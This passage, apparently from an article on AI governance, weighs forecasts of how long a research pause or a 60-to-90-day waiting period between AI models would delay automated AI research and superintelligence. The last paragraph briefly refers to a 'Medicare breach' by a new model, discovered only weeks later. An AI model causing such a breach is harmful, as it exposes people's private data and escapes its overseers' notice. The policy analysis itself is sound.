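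This forecast deserves some caution. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay, and the group's earlier forecasts had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up as large as the one it inferred from METR's report. The group also favours a pause in AI research, so it had hoped for much more than six weeks. But the three-day estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of ten for the true figure to be a month.

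Engineers improving the security of the next model's weights get the full six weeks before training begins, while a parliament drafting a law on dangerous capabilities gets about three more days before those capabilities arrive.

Amodei rejects a full pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland replies that making AI safe will take many years of slower development, much longer than America's lead over China, and therefore requires an agreement between the two countries. If Lifland's estimate is right, no single company could delay development for long enough.

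A rule that applied to every new model would have a larger effect. Amodei proposes that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones, and Anthropic will try a 14-day wait. Lifland estimates that the longer wait would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. Gould and Bostock's *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026) uses the same group's forecasting model and finds that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. These delays are shorter than the year or two that Amodei had hoped slowing down might gain. During the wait, researchers would continue to use the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

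A waiting period also gives people time to discover what a new model has done, provided they look soon enough. If the Medicare breach had happened on the first day of a 60-day wait, OpenAI would have recorded it six days before the wait ended, and Services Australia would have received the email 23 days after it ended.
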